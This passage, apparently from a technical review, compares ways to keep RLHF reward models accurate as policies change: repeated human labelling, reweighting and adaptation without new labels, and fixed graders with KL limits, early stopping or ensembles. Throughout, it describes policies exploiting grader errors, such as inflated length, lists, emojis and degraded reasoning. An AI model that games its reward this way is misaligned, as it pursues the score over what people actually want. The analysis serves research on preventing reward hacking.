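Anthropic used such cycles for about five weeks, updating its models roughly once a week. Its labellers were US crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, and freelancers from Upwork. The researchers selected them mainly for the quality and variety of their writing. Workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies.

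In each cycle, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new preference models on the combined data, and used those models to train new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which would have made the next round of labels less varied too. The team therefore gave workers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and from different cycles.

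Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but those policies had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, the researchers trained two preference models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from the initial models. The second used an even split from the initial models, models that picked the highest-scoring of several drafts, and policies from the weekly cycles. They then used each preference model to train a 52-billion-parameter policy, keeping all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data preference model.

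This is good evidence that the choice of outputs to label matters, as well as the number. But only a third of the mixed labels came from the weekly policies. Another third came from models that picked the best of several drafts, and those labels could have produced much of the gain by showing the preference model better answers. The researchers also warn that their workforce changed during the project and probably improved, so the later labels may have been more reliable.

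*Llama 2* (2023) describes a weekly schedule on a larger scale. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model, and recorded how much better it was. Meta used more than 1.4 million of these comparisons to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and to produce five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, it collected labels on answers from the previous one, because it believed a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar outputs.

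To track that accuracy, the team held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch. Accuracy rose as labels accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. On the combined helpfulness test, the final helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63% of the time. Agreement was 81% on pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better and 55% where the difference was negligible or unclear.

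These results do not show how much fresh labels helped, because later reward models were trained on more labels as well as newer ones. Meta also scored its policies with a more general reward model, trained on public data, to check whether its own reward models' scores were diverging from human preferences. The team found no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might have helped prevent it, but did not train a comparison model without the updates.

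### Why new outputs need old ones beside them

If people label only the latest policy's outputs, they can miss a problem that all of those outputs share. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds a bonus to every answer that contains a stock phrase. If both answers in a pair contain the phrase, the bonus cancels out of the difference between their scores, so people's choices between them cannot correct the error. Similarly, in the length example, a policy that writes only 600-word answers would give people no chance to choose a shorter one.

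*Alignment Tampering* (2026) used repeated rounds of labelling to try to remove an unwanted bias that training had amplified. Each round sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and trained a new reward model on the old and new labels together. Later rounds suppressed the bias but lost some of the improvement in win rate. Nearly all of the new answers had the bias, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers. These diluted the older comparisons in which only the preferred answer was biased, but they gave little direct evidence about whether the bias was good or bad. Because GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, the experiment tests the procedure but doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

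A team can reduce this problem by comparing the current policy's outputs with those of other models. Ziegler and colleagues included outputs from the starting model in their progress checks, Anthropic compared outputs from several versions of its policy, and Meta drew each pair of answers from two model variants. These comparisons let people reject a habit that appears in all of the newest policy's outputs.

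### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between versions, the team collected new conversations from users and internal testers and had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. The team then trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

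The researchers tested each reward model on later batches of labels, which shows how accurate it was before and after training on the new batch. Depending on the task, annotators either judged replies in an existing conversation or chatted with the character themselves.

| New batch | Existing conversations: before | After | Live chats: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57% | 72% | 50% | 64% |
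| November 2024 | 56% | 73% | 51% | 63% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 74% | 55% | 67% |

On live chats, the reward model's accuracy was often close to chance until it was trained on the new labels. Training on a new batch also only slightly reduced its accuracy on older ones. These results are some of the clearest evidence for continued labelling, but other things changed between batches besides the policy. The company added image generation and revised some of its questions to annotators, and users' conversations may have changed too.

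The same data show a limit to labelling in batches. On existing conversations, the September reward model scored 55.8% on the November batch, and the October model, which had learned from an additional batch, scored 55.7%. October's labels greatly improved accuracy on October's outputs but not on November's. When a team refits a grader and then trains a new policy, the grader has to score a policy whose outputs nobody has labelled yet, so good accuracy on the latest batch may not carry over.

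Continued labelling did not prevent overoptimisation when Meta trained version 12. The reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The team then decided to keep the win rate measured by the reward model below 65%, which amounts to limiting optimisation as well as updating that model. Version 12 also used too many emojis, which Meta corrected partly by changing its instructions to annotators. More labels under the old instructions might not have fixed the problem.

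Nie and colleagues also tested the value of fresh prompts. They trained two versions of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest policy and one on prompts from conversations with earlier policies. The fresh prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6%. This supports keeping training data current, but it does not measure the value of new labels. Engagement is also a narrow goal, and the results may not carry over to an assistant meant to give accurate advice.

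Other recent sources give less information about how developers update their graders. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes repeated training of an agent that operates a computer. Between runs, the developers add new human demonstrations, generate others with updated models, and choose tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible for the current agent. These changes update the agent's training data rather than a grader's human labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says in a brief general note that production teams usually update their preference data and reward models repeatedly. The note names no laboratory and gives no schedule or accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence of what any particular company does.

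### The cost of labels and the wait for them

The obvious objection to repeated labelling is that it is "naturally expensive and time-consuming" (*RLHF Deciphered*). The expense was small in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Their contractors compared two clips in three to five seconds, but text takes longer to judge. An average example in Meta's *Llama 2* data contained about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, including the earlier conversation.

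At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per label, Anthropic's 22,000 comparisons from its weekly policies would have cost $22,000, and Meta's 1.4 million about $1.4 million. Agents that interact with people can need a lot of data even for one task. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers first collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked an agent to build a tower. They then ran two cycles of feedback and retraining on that task alone, and did not settle how best to alternate feedback with retraining.

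Labelling throughout training doesn't have to require more labels. In both Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation test and Anthropic's controlled comparison, the two conditions used the same number of labels, and the one with labels on later outputs did better. A team with a fixed budget can therefore save some of it for later, as long as it buys enough labels at the start to train a usable reward model. Spreading out the labelling mainly adds organisational work and time spent waiting for results.

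That wait can be longer than the training itself. In *Llama 2*, each step of reinforcement learning on the largest model took about 330 seconds, and a run had 200 to 400 steps. A run therefore took between 18 and 37 hours, while batches of labels came a week apart. To get labels during a run, the team would have needed people to return them within hours, and would have faced the quality-control problems that Ziegler and colleagues encountered. Weekly batches leave more time to check the labels, but the policy finishes a whole run before anyone labels its new outputs.

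## The case for correcting the grader without new human labels

Old labels remain valid when the policy changes. If people preferred one summary to another in January, they would probably still prefer it in March. The team can therefore refit the reward model to the same labels, weighting them differently, which takes only computing time.

Unlabelled outputs from the current policy also take no extra work to collect, because training already generates them. They show which kinds of text the grader now has to score, but not what people think of that text.

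Refitting also avoids waiting for human labels. Ackermann and colleagues spent 52 minutes on each refit, between stages of policy training that took 169 minutes each. Two refits lengthened the run by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the original comparisons but count each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. They call this off-policy corrected reward modelling. If people chose output $y_c$ over output $y_r$ for prompt $x$, the comparison's importance weight is

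$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the first policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. Suppose the current policy is three times as likely as the first to write the chosen output and twice as likely to write the rejected one. The comparison then counts six times. If the current policy is half as likely to write each output, the comparison counts a quarter as much as before. People's preferences don't appear in the formula because their opinion of two given texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

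The refit minimises the weighted Bradley–Terry loss. Averaged over the first policy's pairs, this equals the ordinary loss over the current policy's pairs:

$$E_{\pi_1}[\,w L\,] = E_{\pi_i}[\,L\,].$$

As the number of labels grows without limit, the refitted model approaches the best one available for the current policy, which solves the problem of covariate shift under misspecification.

With limited labels, a few comparisons can dominate the fit. The average weight is always 1, so the variance of the weights is $E_{\pi_1}[w^2]-1$, and

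$$E_{\pi_1}[w^2] = E_{\pi_i}[w] \ge e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \| \pi_1)}.$$

The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the 2 appears because each comparison has two outputs. A common rule of thumb divides the number of comparisons by $E_{\pi_1}[w^2]$ to estimate how many equally weighted comparisons would be as informative. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, the divisor is at least 7.4. At 6 nats, the divergence at which Ziegler and colleagues held one of their style policies, it is at least 163,000. By this estimate, the 278,496 comparisons in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments would be about as informative at 6 nats as fewer than two equally weighted comparisons.

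Their own error bound has the same weakness. It grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight rises tenfold, keeping the bound the same takes about 100 times as many labels.

The researchers therefore flatten the weights. They replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the first policy's probability and 10% of the current policy's, which caps the ratio at 10. They then raise the ratio to the power 0.001. Since $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002, even the comparisons most relevant to the current policy count at most about 0.2% more than normal. A comparison that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the first counts about 10% less.

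They tested the method on Reddit summaries and short chatbot requests, using models rather than people to judge the results. A reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold grader, which both labelled the comparisons and judged the trained policies. Averaged over three runs, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with a fixed reward model and 73.6% with two refits. On the chatbot task, two models each gained about 3 percentage points. In another summarisation test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final verdicts, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

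Much of the improvement may come from a change to the KL penalty. After each refit, the researchers measured the policy's distance from its latest version instead of from the starting model, which let the policy move further overall. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, training with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Weakening the ordinary penalty instead did not match the full method.

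The remaining 4 points could come from the weights, the refitting itself, or chance. Refitting a model on the old labels with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but the reported ablations did not include this comparison. It matters here because the flattened weights are nearly equal.

### Making new outputs resemble labelled ones

Reweighting can only use texts that people have already compared. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also train on the new texts without labeling them. A reward model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, then converts the embedding into a score. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output layer called a critic.

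At each step, the critic learns to give labelled old texts higher values than unlabelled new ones, within a limit on how sharply its values can change. The gap between the two groups' average values estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other's. The network then adjusts the embeddings to shrink this distance, while the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the old comparisons keeps the embeddings useful for predicting preferences. If the method works, good new texts end up near good old ones, and the old scoring rule applies to both.

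Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound on the reward model's error on new texts:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, $K$ limits how quickly its score can change from one text to a similar one, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The bound also assumes that people's preferences change gradually between similar texts. This assumption can fail, because changing one figure in an accurate summary barely alters the text but can make readers prefer a different summary.

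The researchers tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer, using a 2-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a reward model trained only on labelled old texts and with one trained on labelled new texts.

| From old texts to new texts | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations (accuracy) | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to the original informal posts (accuracy) | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
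| Ten safety examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

On the translated posts, DIAL did as well as new labels, but the researchers had kept the original labels, so the old preferences were certain to apply. Whole essays were harder. They ran from 200 to 600 words, compared with 10 to 100 for the fragments, and human scorers could consider things no fragment shows, such as how the parts fit together. On them, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap that new labels closed. Two simpler methods without new labels both reached 0.567, almost the same as DIAL.

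Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, on 227 prompts that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled one response to each and adapted the reward model to those responses. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as complying or refusing. The task suits DIAL because every prompt has a known correct response that stays the same as the policy changes.

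The length example shows how DIAL can fail. Suppose the old answers run from 100 to 300 words and the new ones from 300 to 600. DIAL could match the longest new answers with the longest old ones, and the reward model would keep favouring longer answers. It could also match them in reverse, so that a 600-word answer resembled a 100-word one, and the reward model would correctly favour shorter answers. Both matchings align the two groups perfectly and fit the old labels equally well, so the training data provides no way to tell which is right. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model can find such shortcuts, and suggest more varied new texts as a remedy.

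### Keeping the grader able to tell new outputs apart

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) addresses a different symptom. After policy training, the reward model gave nearly the same score to different answers to the same prompt. The paper's method, MetaRM, is meant to spread these scores out again without losing what the model learned from people.

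They sample $k$ answers to each prompt from the latest policy and measure the spread of their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big).$$

They then move the reward model's weights temporarily in the direction that increases $J$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta).$$

At these temporary weights, they calculate the ordinary loss $L$ on a batch of old comparisons, and use its gradient to update the original weights:

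$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta').$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the sizes of the two steps. To a first approximation, the procedure minimises $L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L \cdot \nabla J$. The second term is lower when a step that improves the fit to old labels also spreads out the new scores, so training favours steps that do both.

But $J$ uses the absolute difference between scores, so it doesn't depend on which answer scores higher. In the length example, $J$ would be the same whether the long answer scored 8 and the short one 6 or the other way round. Close scores may also be correct, since a well-trained policy's answers to the same prompt can be about equally good.

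MetaRM has better human evidence than the other methods here. Dou and colleagues asked people to compare its policies with ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, on samples of 100 test prompts. MetaRM's policy won 67% of comparisons and lost 5% on helpfulness, won 58% and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 54% and lost 27% on Reddit summaries, with the rest tied. GPT-4 also favoured MetaRM on all three. These gains are large, but they come from the best of several rounds, each of which trained the policy again, so selection and extra training may explain part of them.

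MetaRM also stopped improving after a few rounds. In human evaluations of helpfulness, its win rate against the starting model rose from 44% in the first round to 69% in the third, then fell to 65%. For summaries, it peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. Chance could easily produce one such drop with 100 prompts, but win rates fell on all three datasets, according to both people and GPT-4. The grader may have already learned most of what it could from the old labels, although continued optimisation against any imperfect grader could have the same effect.

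### Training the grader on its own verdicts

Another way to avoid human labels is to generate substitutes, as Lang, Huang and Li (2024) did in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, a forerunner of the more recent methods. In their more successful version, they sampled ten outputs per prompt from a trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they treated its highest-scoring output as preferred and a random output from another group as rejected. They added these comparisons to the human ones, refitted the reward model and trained the policy again. Another version trained the reward model to represent what different outputs for the same prompt had in common, without adding any comparisons.

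The artificial labels are based on the assumption that the meaning a policy repeats most often is the best one. That assumption is plausible for a question with a single answer. But if training has taught the policy a bad habit, most of its outputs may share it, and the new labels will favour it.

On 805 instructions, people preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time. An earlier study found a rate of 55.1% for ordinary training, and a difference this small could be chance. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method as a baseline, it did worse than ordinary training on summaries, with a win rate of 57.1% compared with 62.9%, though results varied widely between runs.

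Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model continuously. Their method, SAVE, adds an output layer that predicts the average score $V(x)$ of the current policy's answers to a prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and the reward model scores each one. SAVE labels an answer good if it scores above $V(x)$ and bad if it scores below. Answers too close to $V(x)$ are ambiguous, so SAVE leaves them out, though it becomes less strict as training goes on. With one good answer scoring $R_+$ and one bad answer scoring $R_-$, the loss is

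$$\ell = -\log\sigma(R_+ - V) - \log\sigma(V - R_-).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with each answer compared against the prompt's average. After the update, SAVE adjusts $V$ to the group's new average, rescores the same answers and uses the new scores to train the policy.

In the length example, the long answer scores above the average, so SAVE would label it good and train the reward model to score it even higher, making the error worse. The method can still help with inconsistent errors, because the reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a random mistake on one prompt may conflict with its scores on others. A consistent preference for length does not conflict with those scores. Wang and colleagues argue that training the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses and so supplies useful examples, but their proof assumes that the self-generated loss is sensitive to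 the reward model's true errors. In the length example, that loss falls as the reward model becomes more confident in its mistake.

The measured gains are modest. SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six public benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. Further training on existing preference data reached 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy reached 76.5% and 76.4%. The design was also fragile. Replacing the learned $V$ with each group's average score lowered accuracy to about 69%, while simply pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest hardly changed accuracy. The benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's outputs.

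Wang and colleagues also tested the policies, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the stronger policy's win rate was 53.3% with SAVE and 51.7% with ordinary training. On the harder Arena-Hard test, it was 33.5% with SAVE and 30.2% with ordinary training, but the policy had scored 31.9% before any reinforcement learning, so SAVE's net gain was only 1.6 points. R2M, a method that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, reached 52.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.6% on Arena-Hard. The researchers note that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

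### When the old labels don't contain the answer

Reweighting old labels can't reveal people's view of a new kind of output if that view can't be inferred from those labels. Suppose two groups of readers both welcome extra detail up to 300 words, but beyond that one group still wants more and the other finds it tiresome. Both groups would label answers of up to 300 words identically, so a team training on either group's labels for those answers would get the same reward model and the same policy, and would collect the same unlabelled outputs. Any correction based only on those labels and outputs would therefore produce the same grader for both groups, and it would be wrong about longer answers for at least one of them.

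Real cases are often less extreme. The old comparisons may include a few long answers, and reweighting can give them more influence, but it can't help if there are none. If the first policy produced a certain kind of output once in a million samples, even Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 comparisons would probably contain no examples of it. A reward model also starts from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may correctly predict that readers dislike padding. Checking that prediction would still require asking readers, because the unlabelled outputs don't show what readers prefer.

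The objection therefore applies most strongly when training produces kinds of outputs that people haven't judged before. Correction without new labels is more likely to work when the new outputs differ in ways that don't affect people's preferences, like the language of a translated post, or when the old labels cover the right cases but the reward model gives them too little weight.

### Comparing correction with real relabelling

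None of these five papers compares a policy trained with a corrected grader to one whose grader received new human labels on the policy's latest outputs. DIAL's essay test comes closest, because the reward model it was compared with was trained on human scores of the new texts, but students wrote those texts and no policy was being trained. Ackermann and colleagues mention relabelling as an alternative but set it aside as costly and slow. In their simulation, however, the gold grader could have labelled the new outputs as easily as the old ones.

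A fair test would pause a training run once the policy had changed substantially, then continue it in several branches. One branch would keep the old reward model, and another would refit it on the old labels with equal weights. Other branches would each apply one of the corrections or add 500, 2,000 or 10,000 new human comparisons of the paused policy's outputs. All branches would use the same KL penalty and the same amount of policy training. People would then label a separate audit set from the paused policy to measure how well each grader agrees with them, and compare the final policies' outputs.

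Such a test would show how many new labels a correction could replace. If a reweighted reward model agreed with people as well as one given 2,000 new comparisons, the correction would have saved about $2,000 at Lambert's lower estimate, plus the time spent waiting for labels. The audit set would need enough outputs with features that the old outputs lacked, because the two sides expect different results on those. If correction matched relabelling there too, there would be little reason to keep buying labels for training. If a few hundred new labels beat every correction on those outputs, correction would be useful mainly between batches of labels, or for getting more out of a small batch.

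## The case for a fixed grader and limited optimisation

A grader only has to be accurate on the texts the policy writes. In the length example, the formula $q+\ell$ matches people's judgments exactly on answers of up to 300 words. A team that capped answers at that length could train for as long as it liked without buying or reweighting any labels.

A fixed grader also makes progress easier to track. If the grader never changes, a higher average score on the same prompts means the policy has changed. After a refit, old and new scores are no longer directly comparable.

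Teams rarely know exactly where their grader fails, so they use cruder methods. They limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, stop training early, or build a grader that makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar outputs.

### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose the starting model writes some unfamiliar kind of output with probability $p$, and the trained policy writes it with probability $q$. The KL divergence between them is then at least

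$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

so a cap on the divergence also caps $q$. If the starting model writes such an output once in a million samples, a cap of 0.1 nats keeps the policy's rate below about 1.2%. A cap of 1 nat allows about 9.5%, and 6 nats, the tighter of the two limits in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, allows about 48%. These are worst cases, which training would approach only if the grader heavily overrated that kind of output. But overrated outputs are exactly what the limit is supposed to guard against, and only a very tight one rules them out.

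Gao and colleagues make the related point that a policy can use up a lot of KL on changes that don't affect any score, while a well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially using little KL.

The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, which may not have written the labelled outputs. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small Google model on dialogue, using labels on answers from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. Keeping the Google model close to its starting point did not necessarily keep its outputs close to those answers.

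### Stopping before the grader fails

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. At a given distance, it raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

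If so, a team could drop the penalty, save checkpoints (copies of the policy) during training, and keep the best one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, stopping a run with the help of a reward-hacking detector worked better than constraining the policy with a KL penalty throughout training.

The best checkpoint is hard to identify because the grader's score keeps rising after actual quality peaks, and a KL divergence that was safe in an earlier run may not be safe in a new one. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had a gold grader.

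*EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after several consecutive declines on downstream evaluations, which test the policy without using the grader, and keeping the best checkpoint. In a simulation, this rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs too early. But the training curves were synthetic, and those for failing runs followed Gao and colleagues' results, so the simulation shows that the rule works if real failures follow the same pattern. The rule also needs a reliable evaluation, which for advice or creative writing usually means asking people.

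This takes fewer labels than retraining a reward model. Comparing each of ten checkpoints with the starting model 400 times would take 4,000 human labels and cost about $4,000 at Lambert's lower estimate. The team can collect the labels after the run, without pausing training. Each win rate would have a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so two checkpoints would need to differ by about 7 points for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. This check would catch a collapse but could easily miss the start of a slow decline.

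### Several reward models instead of one

A team can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for an output:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

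The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so that disagreement lowers the reward. Here is an invented case in which one of five reward models badly overrates answer B:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-penalised ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

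Training on the mean would favour B, while the other two rules favour A.

Taking the minimum score across reward models requires their scores to share a common zero, and Bradley–Terry fitting does not provide one. If one model's scores were all 10 points higher than the others', its score would never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on $(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$ during fitting, which pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero.

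Coste and colleagues used a gold grader with 7 billion parameters and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-penalised scores prevented overoptimisation up to $n = 12{,}500$, but the mean score did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, those two scores reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

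The simulation's results were encouraging, but its main source of error was random label noise, which ensembles handle well. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data for dialogue and summarisation, with more mixed results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries agreed with people about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on summaries made the disagreements larger.

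Ensembles helped most when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model found more overoptimisation when it judged the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

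The policy learned some bad habits that no member of the ensemble detected. About 8% of the labelled dialogue answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. On a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

In the length example, five reward models fitted to the same short answers would all give the 600-word answer a score of 8. The mean and the minimum would both be 8 and the variance would be zero, so no way of combining the scores would lower the reward.

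LLM judges can share errors too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to judge answers to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's true accuracy fell.

Pretraining several models costs too much for most teams. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys cheaper designs, such as one network with several output layers, or a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. But output layers on one network share its pretraining, so they lack the variety in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

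### Rufus-Air: a fixed reward model in a large training run

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages without commissioning any new human labels. In the last stage, the team trained the policy against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model that they left unchanged.

The team limited optimisation partly through the order of the stages. Mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, came early. The reward model came last so that the policy would spend less time training on a score it could exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an earlier case in which DeepSeek's policy exploited a helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning.

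The Amazon team also chose prompts whose answers its reward model could assess reliably, which ruled out prompts about following detailed instructions or using tools. When the team trained on prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose only slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ignoring the human preference labels that came with them. It also reduced positive scores for overlong answers.

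Instead of collecting fresh labels, the team monitored the length of the policy's answers, its results on other benchmarks, and the reward model's scores on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests. It released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Scores on instruction following and competition mathematics had changed by at most 1.3 points during the stage. On Arena-Hard v2, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

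Scoring separate prompts shows whether the gains extend beyond the training prompts, but the same reward model scored both sets. If it overrated a certain style, its scores would rise on both. The other benchmarks check for lost skills, but they barely measure whether people like the answers. The final win rates are better evidence because they come from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, but they still aren't human judgments. The run shows that a large team can get sizeable gains from a fixed reward model without obvious damage to other skills, but it doesn't show how closely the reward model agreed with people by iteration 29.

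### Checking a fixed judge on the policy's own answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked their grader throughout training. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, a language model with about 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability $p$ that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They adjusted its estimates with two constants:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(1.036\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} - 0.556\right).$$

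An estimate of 50%, for example, becomes a reward of 0.36. The constants were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then kept fixed.

They used the judge to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps of 256 answers, or 25,600 in all. A program compared every answer with an answer key, but this result did not affect the training. The researchers could therefore measure the judge's expected calibration error on the answers it was actually scoring. To calculate this error, they sorted the answers into ten equal ranges of predicted probability and averaged the gaps between prediction and outcome:

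$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar r_b - a_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in range $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average predicted probability and $a_b$ is the fraction that are correct. Suppose a judge gives 50 answers an 80% chance of being correct and 35 are correct, then gives another 50 a 20% chance and 12 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, so the error is 0.07.

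The judge's error during training was 0.074. A "softmax judge", which used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from how likely the model was to write each option letter next, had an error of 0.141. Since a judge can be well calibrated and still useless, the researchers also checked how well it ranked answers. It scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the softmax judge.

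The policy did not learn to inflate its reward either. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below its true accuracy for all 100 steps. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as after training on the answer key (76.9%).

This is good evidence that a frozen grader can stay accurate on a new policy, but the conditions were favourable. An answer key defines correctness the same way for every answer, whereas people may like extra detail in a short answer and dislike it in a long one. The run was also short. Anthropic's two preference models, each trained on half the data, began to diverge only after about 150,000 samples, nearly six times as many as this run produced. The experiment covered only one policy, on mathematics, with a single random seed.

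The judge did worse in another run, where the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. A KL limit would not have prevented this, because the change was in the prompts, and a KL limit restricts only the policy's answers to them. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

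### What the limits give up

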